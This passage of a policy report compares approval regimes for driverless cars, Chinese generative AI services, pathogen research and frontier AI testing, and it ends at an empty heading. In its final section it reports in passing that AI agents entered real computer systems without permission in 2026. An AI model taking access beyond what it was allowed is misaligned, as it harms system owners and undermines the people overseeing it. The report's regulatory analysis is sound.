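The fine was small by comparison. Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000. An administrative law judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, the maximum daily fine of $7,500 for each of the 15 days the CPUC lacked full details, according to the CPUC ruling. Cruise raised its offer, and the CPUC fined it $112,500 in June 2024. Cruise also agreed to send collision reports to the CPUC and NHTSA, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, also opened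 investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive.

A company that expects only a fine of $7,500 a day might reasonably decide to stay quiet for a few weeks. It would be much less likely to do so if it could lose the whole service as a result. The threat of revocation is therefore the main incentive to follow the reporting rules.

### Could a stricter review have found the fault?

More test miles would probably not have helped. The October collision was the first in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles of driving. Suppose a fault causes one serious failure every *M* miles on average. The chance that it shows up at least once in *m* miles of testing is

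1 − e^(−*m*/*M*)

If *M* is five million, the 50,000 miles that California now requires at each stage would have about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 15 million miles. All the companies with California testing permits together drove just over nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The estimate of *M* comes from a single accident and could easily be several times too high or too low, but a 50,000-mile test would usually miss even a fault ten times as common.

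A reviewer who asked the right question could have found the fault without an accident. Engineers could have placed a dummy under a car on a test track and watched what the software did. Before the accident, though, the reviewer would have had to choose that test from thousands of unusual situations. Still, Cruise had a software fix within a month, so the fault was not hard to understand once somebody looked for it. A written safety case might prompt such questions if the DMV's staff challenge the company's list of hazards instead of only checking that it exists.

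### Did the permit stop Cruise, or did the accident?

One could argue that the permit system deserves little credit. Reports of Cruise cars blocking streets and fire crews had accumulated for over a year, and neither agency had suspended Cruise over them. The DMV acted after an accident in a large city severely injured a woman and drew more press coverage than any earlier Cruise incident. On this reading, publicity would have forced Cruise off the road under any system of regulation.

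The order of events counts against the second half of that argument. For three weeks after the collision, Cruise kept its service running and continued talks with the DMV about a plan to expand its fleet. Much of the publicity had also shifted to the Nissan's driver, as Cruise wanted. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October, but Cruise didn't pause its service in other states until after California had acted. If Cruise had not needed a permit, the state would probably have needed a court order or Cruise's cooperation to stop the service, and either would have taken longer.

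The first half of the argument is much harder to answer. The suspension took 22 days from the collision and only 11 from the day the DMV received the full video, but it still depended on an accident serious enough for officials to notice. If each serious failure leads to suspension with probability *s*, a dangerous service will have on average

1 ÷ *s*

serious failures before it stops. With *s* at 90% the average is 1.1, but at 20% it is five. Accurate reporting raises *s*, which is why incident reports belong among the conditions of a permit. In the Cruise case *s* was uncomfortably low at first, because the DMV missed the dragging on 3 October and found out about it indirectly.

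Even with perfect reporting, this rule allows at least one failure. Society can tolerate that when a failure injures one person and the regulator can take the fleet off the road the same day. The rule is much less suitable for an activity whose first failure could be catastrophic, or that nobody can stop once it has begun.

### Permits issued and suspended

Outsiders can count permit holders more easily than refusals. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles* (2021) reported that 55 companies could test with a safety driver and six without one. The DMV had suspended one testing permit because the company failed to file its annual report. Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024* reported that by early 2025, 31 companies could test with a safety driver, six could test without one, and three were authorised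 for deployment.

These totals don't show the approval rate or why the number of testers fell. Some companies may have lost permits, but others may have run out of money or stopped testing in California.

The six companies allowed to test without a driver in early 2025 were Apollo, AutoX, Nuro, Waymo, WeRide and Zoox. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) listed Tesla for tests with a safety driver in March 2025, but Tesla was not one of the six. Cruise was no longer on either list.

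The CPUC approved Waymo and Cruise on the same day, under the same rules and after reviewing the same kind of safety plan, although the city had already reported that Cruise accounted for most of the unplanned stops. The city asked the CPUC to put both approvals on hold. Unlike Cruise, Waymo still held its driverless testing permit in early 2025. But regulators also examined crashes involving Waymo's cars, so keeping a permit is weak evidence that a company's cars are safe.

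### The 2026 rules

The DMV's new regulations address several weaknesses that the Cruise case exposed. Companies must now report system failures, hard braking, stuck cars and miles driven, and provide more information about collisions. Police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which gives the DMV a record that doesn't come from the company itself. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When local officials electronically close off an emergency scene, companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes.

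The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather without suspending its permit. This may be the most useful change, because an agency might hesitate to shut down a whole taxi service over blocked buses but can more easily order the company to halve its fleet until the problem stops. Such a restriction could have addressed San Francisco's complaints before anyone was hurt.

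Companies can now also apply to test and deploy driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, after 500,000 test miles at each stage. The DMV is phasing in some of the rules, so it is too early to compare collision or suspension rates before and after them. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules leave the CPUC's separate requirements for driverless taxis unchanged. If a city objects to a taxi company's expansion, the CPUC may therefore still respond that technical safety is the DMV's responsibility, but the DMV can now impose the gradual limits that San Francisco requested in 2023.

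## China's registration of generative AI services

China has the only large regime that already requires state approval for generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video). Officials question a chatbot themselves before the public may use it, whereas California's regulators judged driverless cars largely on evidence that the companies supplied. The Chinese review appears demanding, but it concentrates on political and other unlawful content and gives little attention to whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

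### Which services must register

The duty to register comes from Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. The article requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The rules don't define those phrases. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice the duty applies to all public-facing AI services, including chatbots and image generators. The Measures leave out research and business tools that the public can't use, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it.

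Article 17 does not clearly require approval before launch. It refers to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let providers file up to ten working days after a service starts. An earlier draft clearly required providers to apply for an assessment before offering generative AI to the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

Scholars have disagreed about whether China licenses these services or merely records them. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, sets out both views. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms now only had to register their assessments with local offices, but Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made the process more like licensing. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and concluded that officials do test public-facing models before launch and can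 keep them offline. Pi and colleagues also describe the system as pre-market approval, though they find no explicit legal basis for its repeated consultations and tests.

Many apps send users' questions to a model that another company has registered. Their developers make only a lighter filing with the local CAC office, without a safety assessment report. This resembles the general permits that Biber and Ruhl describe, because officials have already studied the underlying model. It reasonably saves effort, but an app can behave differently from that model if its developer adds instructions or connects it to other software.

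### From self-assessment to the public list

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains the national procedure. The company gets a form from the provincial CAC office, assesses its own service, and submits a report together with its test questions, blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. It also provides two kinds of test account, one with content filters and one without, which lets officials tell whether acceptable answers come from the model or from a filter.

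The provincial office checks the documents and runs a safety test. If the service fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. If it passes, the file goes to the national CAC, which repeats the document review and does its own technical review. A service that passes this stage receives a registration number and is added to a public list. If it fails, the company must start the registration again.

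The process may be less uniform than the guide suggests. Some of Bit Wise's sources believed that provincial offices ran tests, while others believed that these offices only forwarded files to Beijing. Some lawyers believed the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations.

Test accounts let the reviewer examine a service directly, whereas the US surveillance court had only the applicant's version of the facts. They are less useful for checking how a company collected its training data, and Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

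### The test and its pass marks

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, sets out how to assess a service. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues call it a de facto benchmark for registration. Companies that must register, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped to draft the standard.

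It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

| What is tested | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions judged by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
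| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, for each type such as text or images | None | 4,000 items judged by people, 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable to people, 98% to software |

Companies must update the question banks at least once a month. They also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

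The limit on refusals makes the test harder, because the questions that the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and beliefs. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything political. The model has to distinguish acceptable questions about history from unacceptable ones.

Companies write the question banks for their own assessments, and the standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model before retesting it. A company could easily end up training its model on questions much like those in its own test. The official test is a useful check only if officials ask different questions, and Bit Wise found no official information on what they ask.

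In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported much larger numbers. Companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A later Journal story, summarised by Ben's Bites, described a 2,000-question ideological test and specialised agencies that help companies pass it. Regulators may have relaxed the requirement, or companies may prepare far more questions than the minimum.

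### Counts without refusals

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes the number of services whose applications succeed. The figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) and the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

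| Date | Services registered nationally | Apps filed locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

National registrations averaged 37 a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. The increase may be because more companies are applying, or because the CAC is reviewing applications faster or less closely. ABC Color points out that the totals count neither models nor companies. A separate, older register of algorithms, for which review is largely a formality, had 5,822 entries by November 2025, so a total quoted for China could come from either register.

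The CAC doesn't publish refusals or withdrawals, so nobody outside the government can calculate an approval rate. The Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had registered, but this isn't an approval rate because research institutions had built 60 of those models and may never have meant to release them.

One lawyer told Bit Wise that companies can't really fail, because a company whose model doesn't pass can adjust it and try again. A count of refusals, if published, might therefore be close to zero. The number of test rounds and the reasons for each failed test would be more useful.

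### Repeated rounds of testing

The evidence on strictness so far consists of interviews and press reports, most from 2024. Lawyers told Bit Wise that a company might have to retrain its model several times before the CAC was satisfied. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. In the same report, as recounted by NBC Chicago, a source at an AI company in Hangzhou said its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed only after months of "guessing and adjusting".

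That is a single anonymous account, and the official notices give no waiting times to compare it with. But if it is typical, the modification rate is high and the review is far from routine approval. The reasons may be left unclear partly on purpose, because a company that knew exactly which answers had failed could correct only those. Unclear reasons also give companies a motive to restrict their models more than the rules require.

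The review may have become easier since then. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications and was considering thorough review only for high-risk models. In August 2024, when 190 models had been registered, the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the process and reduce companies' costs. The number of registered models has since grown more than sixfold. Some local governments also reward registration. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

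### What the review looks for

Regulators can screen strictly for one danger and ignore another. The chance of refusal (*d* in the earlier formula) may be high for a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party and low for one that explains how to make a pathogen more infectious.

The standard's list of risks is the best public evidence of its priorities. It requires at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The core values group includes subversion of state power, separatism, harm to the national image, violence and terrorism. None of the 31 entries mentions hacking, biological weapons or loss of human control over an AI system. Officials could place a question about making a weapon under terrorism, national security or "other content prohibited by laws", but a company can meet the minimum numbers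 without including such a question.

An average score can also hide a serious fault. If *w* is the share of test questions on a topic and *s* is the share of those that the model answers acceptably, then

overall score = sum of *w* · *s* over all topics

Suppose a company includes 20 questions on hacking in a bank of 2,000, so that *w* is 1%. A model that answers all 20 with working attack instructions but makes no other mistakes scores about 99% and passes. If political questions make up 40% of the bank, a model that mishandles 30% of them and nothing else scores 88% and fails. The refusal test also averages results this way. A test for catastrophic risks would need a separate pass mark for each risk.

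A dangerous capability test would also have to measure what a model could help a determined person do, perhaps with expert prompting and extra software, whereas the Chinese standard examines whether a model's answers are acceptable. The standard also requires companies to look for backdoors, meaning hidden triggers in a model, and for vulnerabilities in their code. These checks protect the model from attackers but don't show how much the model could help them.

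Another limitation is that registration, though it comes before public release, is too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. After an important update, the standard requires a company to repeat its safety assessment but does not require officials to repeat theirs. A model could therefore gain a dangerous ability between official reviews.

The system could still help control dangerous models. Officials already have access to services before launch, accounts without filters and the power to keep a service offline. Bit Wise suggests that such a licensing system could become a formidable way to govern frontier risks. For that, the CAC would need testers who understand biology and hacking, and a way to get access to models before their developers release them.

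### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Chinese rules have begun to mention some of these dangers, though mostly outside the registration test. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes emergency guidelines, updated in September 2025, that cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. The guidelines recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. China also amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), Article 20 now directs the state to strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The paper adds that China is preparing a mandatory standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

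Registration has spread to new products. The services approved in September and October 2026 included three that run on mobile phones and one that imitates human conversation and personality. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which compares the reach of different countries' rules, gives China a score of 3 for control of AI output and 0 for control of agents. China still has no comprehensive AI law, although its planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one.

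Enforcement has grown too. In July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT because they lacked the necessary licences, according to the lawyers 解 and 赵 in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). Three years later the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of services and apps registered or filed by October 2026. The products may have broken many different rules, but the figure suggests that many Chinese AI products either avoid the review or break rules after it.

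### Public order or censorship

The government says the system protects the public and also helps the industry. Article 1 of the Measures, in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, lists the aims as the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens. More than 700 million people in China use generative AI, so a chatbot that spreads false information or leaks personal data can harm many people. Several of the listed risks, such as discrimination, defamation and invasion of privacy, would also worry regulators in democracies.

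Critics see the registration system mainly as censorship. The Financial Times called the tests an expansion of the country's censorship regime. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that officials fear chatbots could lead people to question the party. On this view, stricter review makes matters worse because it suppresses more legitimate speech. The share of political questions that companies reportedly had to prepare supports the critics, as does the standard's list, which begins with subversion.

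Political controls have not obviously stifled Chinese AI, although the Wall Street Journal also warned in 2024 that they might. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, writes that the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek restored leaders' confidence in the country's AI. It also finds that policy since 2017 has swung between control and growth, depending on how leaders judge China's technology and economy. If registration follows the same pattern, the CAC could relax its tests when the economy is weak, even as the models become more dangerous.

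## Approval of dangerous pathogen research and hazardous materials

Chinese officials test a model after its developer has trained it, which is too late if the work itself is the hazard. In pathogen research, a virus that scientists have made more contagious could start an outbreak if it escaped from the laboratory, so reviewers have to decide before the experiment begins. This makes pathogen review the closest older precedent for approving tests that draw out an AI model's dangerous abilities. The US health department (HHS) created a special review for these pathogen experiments in 2017. Its reviewers were strict with the few projects they received, but they could examine only what other officials chose to send them.

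### The 2017 framework

In 2012 scientists published two experiments in which they altered bird flu so it could spread between mammals. Two years later the US government paused funding for work expected to make influenza or two kinds of coronavirus more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The pause ended when HHS adopted its review.

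*Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (HHS, 2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Such a pathogen is "enhanced" if it results from making a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. Pathogens found in nature do not count as enhanced, and the framework also exempts surveillance and vaccine production.

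A scientist first applies for a grant in the usual way, and other scientists judge the quality of the proposal. If the funding agency is considering the project and "reasonably anticipates" that it will create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, the agency must refer it to a review group in HHS. The group draws on specialists in fields such as biosafety, law, ethics and public health. It examines an analysis of the risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks, and applies eight criteria:

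- Independent experts have found the science sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
- No equally effective method would be safer.
- The scientists and their institution have shown that they can work safely and respond to accidents.
- The scientists are likely to communicate the results responsibly.
- The type of funding lets officials manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
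- The research is ethically justifiable.

The group must recommend against any project that fails one of these criteria. The criterion on safer methods is the most useful for other fields, because the applicant must justify creating the hazard at all, as well as show how to contain it.

The group only gave advice. The funding agency made the decision, wrote any safety measures into the grant and checked that the scientists followed them. NIH therefore chose which of its projects went to review and also made the final decision on them. The framework required pre-authorisation only for work funded by HHS, so a privately funded laboratory didn't need this approval. A separate programme regulates anyone who holds listed pathogens, whoever funds the work.

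### Four reviews

The review group has considered four projects, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinates the group. Two were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted. In 2018 the group found both acceptable with changes, and NIAID, NIH's infectious disease institute, made those changes conditions of the grants. GAO examined both awards and found that the added conditions matched the group's recommendations.

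The other two projects were referred in 2019 and 2024. The group judged the enhanced-pathogen work in both unacceptable as proposed. NIAID funded the 2019 project without that work and did not fund the 2024 project.

HHS has described the 2019 decision inconsistently. In an earlier account, it reported that the group had found some of the enhanced-pathogen work acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIAID then chose safer methods anyway. The two accounts might be compatible if "as proposed" means without those safeguards. But the approval rate is three out of four in the earlier account and two out of four in the current one.

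On either account, the group approved nothing unchanged. Four cases can't support a reliable rate, but this doesn't look like routine approval.

### Work that officials never referred

The trigger matters as much as the review. If *t* is the share of bad projects that officials refer, and *d* is again the chance that the reviewers refuse a bad one, the system refuses only

*t* · *d*

of all bad projects. A group that refuses 90% of the bad projects it sees, but receives only a fifth of them, stops 18%. Its approval rate would give no hint of the other four-fifths.

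GAO found in 2023 that HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean more likely than not to some people and certain to others. HHS officials agreed that the wording was open to interpretation. NIH officials called it adequate, but NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to "err on the side of inclusion", which suggests that the original wording was not clear enough. Every project the review group had reviewed by September 2022 came from NIAID, one of NIH's 27 institutes and centres.

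*NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article from the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, reports a draft finding by the government's biosecurity advisory board that NIH referred few projects for closer scrutiny.

A small number of referrals could still be appropriate. The board had concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of such research needed extra review, and scientists may have avoided proposing experiments that would trigger it. GAO criticised the definition but did not count the projects that NIH should have referred but did not. Such a count would require independent experts to read a sample of the grants that NIH had kept out of the review.

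The best-documented disputed case is a set of grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a US research organisation that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH decided that the bat coronaviruses involved fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that they could infect humans, and it did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to people. This shows a weakness in the trigger, which depends on predicting the result of an experiment that scientists run because they don't know the result.

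NIH instead relied on a grant condition that required EcoHealth to stop and report if the altered viruses grew more than a set amount. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards* (2023), an audit by the department's Inspector General, found that this safeguard worked badly. NIH learned of growth above the limit only from a late progress report, which it did not follow up on until nearly two years after it was due. EcoHealth disputed that the report was late and that the viruses had shown enhanced growth.

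The auditors recommended that NIH check whether NIAID staff were following their own instruction to err on the side of inclusion. They did not conclude that NIH had broken the referral rule, and they did not judge the science. A single discretionary decision by NIH not to refer the plan meant that no outside reviewer examined it, and the remaining protection relied on the grant holder to report its own results on time.

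### Lists and judgements

A regulator could avoid vague definitions by listing the pathogens that need approval, as the US Federal Select Agent Program does. Laboratories that hold a listed pathogen must register, follow safety plans and accept inspections.

A list is clear, but it can miss new dangers. In April 2021 an institution voluntarily told the programme about planned work that could enhance SARS-CoV-2. Seven months later the programme listed hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the original SARS virus. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University reported a hybrid of two SARS-CoV-2 strains, which the new entry did not cover.

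Listing SARS-CoV-2 itself would have caused the opposite problem. Laboratories would have had to report each patient sample that contained it, and only registered laboratories could have developed treatments that required manipulating it. GAO notes that the law allows emergency exemptions from such rules for at most 60 days, far less than the pandemic lasted.

The number of projects that count as dangerous depends heavily on who defines the category. The 2014 pause affected 21 projects, while the 2017 framework produced four reviews. In 2025 the government suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* in the Chinese science magazine 科技导报 (2026). These totals cover different periods and definitions, and the 2025 suspensions included antibody studies that critics considered low-risk, so the difference between four and 40 does not show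 how many dangerous projects the 2017 framework missed.

### From review to prohibition

In 2024 the White House issued a broader policy meant to combine the 2017 review with rules on research that others could misuse. In early 2025 the 2017 rules still applied, and the new administration had not decided whether to let the policy take effect that May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered stronger oversight and a suspension of federal funding for the most dangerous work. NIH suspended projects in June, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), which also found that HHS had still not implemented the 2023 recommendations on defining what triggers the review and explaining the review to the public.

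The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026 and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. The 2017 framework had a nearly identical list, but reviewers were only asked to take "extra care" with those outcomes. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

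Research that could lead to one of these outcomes goes to a single independent review body, which should answer within 90 days. Missing that target does not count as approval. As in 2017, the body makes a recommendation and the funding agency decides.

The trigger for review has changed more. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category, and an official at the scientist's institution must certify the application. Funding agencies then check the statements. Each year, the review body may also audit up to 25% of those in which scientists stated that the rules did not apply to their work. If a statement is false, a scientist or institution can lose current federal funding and be banned from new life sciences funding for up to five years.

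These audits address the main weakness of the 2017 framework, because a body other than the funding agency can examine work that nobody referred. But 25% is a maximum, so the body could comply without auditing anything. Every proposal for federal life sciences money needs a statement, and NIH alone awarded more than $32 billion in research grants in 2021, so a small body would probably audit far fewer than a quarter.

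If it audits 5% of negative statements and recognises 80% of the dangerous projects among them, it would find 4% of the dangerous projects that scientists had wrongly left out. A five-year ban might still deter deliberate concealment despite the low chance of detection, but not honest mistakes, because scientists who make them don't expect to be wrong.

A ban also gives a scientist with a borderline project more reason to describe it as safe, although the penalties discourage this. Admitting that the work is dangerous now ends its federal funding, whereas in 2017 referral meant delay and perhaps a redesigned experiment.

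Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes the responsibility that the policy places on lead scientists. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports fears that vague wording could make the rules more complicated. According to 科技导报, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

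The policy defines "potential" more precisely than the 2017 framework defined "reasonably anticipated". Relevant experts must expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and a possible but highly unlikely outcome does not count. Experts can still disagree about what is trivial. The decision also depends on whether the result could seriously harm society, and the policy calls for weighing the benefits too.

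It also answers some complaints about secrecy. HHS had kept the names of the 2017 group's members confidential, partly because staff had received threats, so GAO couldn't assess whether the members had the right expertise. The new body must provide its members' names and report publicly each year on its recommendations.

Two large areas remain outside the ban. The government only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop privately funded work. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is also allowed unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern.

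The policy set a deadline of 18 October 2026 for creating the review body and gave agencies until January 2027 to put their guidance in place. The 2025 suspension continues until both exist. Evidence on how often the body refuses or changes a project will take longer to emerge.

### Planted applications

As in its 2009 test of research ethics boards, described earlier, GAO has used fake applications to test controls on radioactive material. A criminal could use such material in a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactivity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses users of the material in some US states, but most states license users themselves.

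In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had applied for licences to buy radioactive material in the names of two invented companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave one company a genuine licence within about a month, and suppliers then agreed to sell it more material than the licence allowed. Maryland's regulators told the other company that they would visit its site, so the investigators withdrew that application. The NRC briefly stopped issuing licences and then told its staff to visit or meet applicants they did not know.

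GAO tried again with three invented companies and reported the results in 2016. Two failed to get a licence. The third succeeded, and suppliers again agreed to sell it more material than it was allowed to have. In 2022 GAO reported that investigators who had no valid licence had bought material from two suppliers, then refused the deliveries.

| Planted test | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive material licences, 2007 | 2 | One granted, one withdrawn before a site visit |
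| Research ethics boards, 2009 | 3 | One approved, two withdrawn after detailed questions |
| Radioactive material licences, 2016 | 3 | One granted, two unsuccessful |
| Purchases of radioactive material, 2022 | 2 reported | Both suppliers agreed to sell |

The 2022 purchases tested the sellers' checks. No regulator had considered an application, so even a perfect licensing review would not have stopped the purchases. After the 2016 test, GAO recommended that sellers verify licences for smaller quantities with the regulator, and by 2022 the NRC had begun work on a rule to require this. The 2009 test had a narrower effect, because closing one board did not change how the others worked.

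A real fraudster might also have withdrawn the application when a reviewer asked detailed questions or planned a visit, and the reviewer would never have recorded a refusal. A site visit also gives the reviewer facts beyond what the applicant wrote, which the surveillance court lacked.

One bad application that gets through disproves the claim that a check always works, but it is very little evidence of how often the check fails. If one of three randomly chosen reviewers approves a bad application, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 91%. GAO's results therefore can't show whether NRC licensing improved between 2007 and 2016. The range may be wrong even for the ethics boards, because GAO did not choose them at random.

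A run of successes needs to be long before it proves much. If a reviewer fails at rate *x*, the chance of catching all of *n* planted applications is

(1 − *x*)ⁿ

A reviewer who misses 5% of bad applications would still catch all three in a test of three 86% of the time. To be 95% confident that a reviewer misses fewer than 5%, a tester would need to plant 59 bad applications and see the reviewer catch every one.

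A planted application also tests only one kind of fault. GAO's investigators invented companies and credentials, which a reviewer can expose by checking whether they are real. It is harder for a reviewer to detect that a respected virologist has underestimated the danger of an experiment, because every document may be genuine. These tests also do not reveal how many real applicants are dishonest, which determines how much harm a weak check does.

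Auditors could test the trigger the same way. They could place fictitious proposals with no usable scientific detail among ordinary grant applications and count how many the agency's staff refer. If staff referred 20 out of 50, the estimate of *t* would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Independent experts would first have to agree which proposals deserved referral. If they couldn't, the definition would be too vague for scientists and officials to apply consistently.

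## Who approves dangerous AI tests and training runs

Under the new US pathogen policy, a body outside the funding agency reviews risky experiments before they begin. AI developers need no outside approval to test whether a model can break into computers, or to train a more capable one. They rely on internal approval steps, which are not pre-authorisation in the ordinary sense because the applicant and the reviewer work for the same company. In 2026 these steps stopped tests, training runs and the release of one model, but mostly after AI agents had entered real computer systems without permission.

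### What the law requires

Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a law that requires an outside body's approval before a developer tests or trains a frontier model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes US state laws that require transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Officials can later compare the company's conduct with that document, but the company doesn't need their approval before a test.

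Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has supported the state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued in June 2026 that transparency alone was no longer enough. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a law that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The document a company writes for the law may also differ from the rules its staff follow. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic likewise has one framework for California and a separate policy of its own. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will submit one account for the law and another "for real".

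### OpenAI's approval steps

OpenAI sorts models into tiers by the harm they could do alone or help someone do. For hacking, the highest tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

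Staff first run automated tests that roughly measure these abilities. They may then have experts try to provoke harmful behaviour and outside organisations evaluate the model. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment" that doesn't rest on any single score. As a precaution, OpenAI treats a test result as the least a model can do, and counts a model as over the threshold if it can't rule that out.

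OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold. It adds safeguards, considers the remaining risk, and withholds the model only if that risk is too high. In September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, then released it the same month with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and to a safety committee of the board, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches the public. Decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, wording that allows a decision neither body has considered.

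### Anthropic's approval steps

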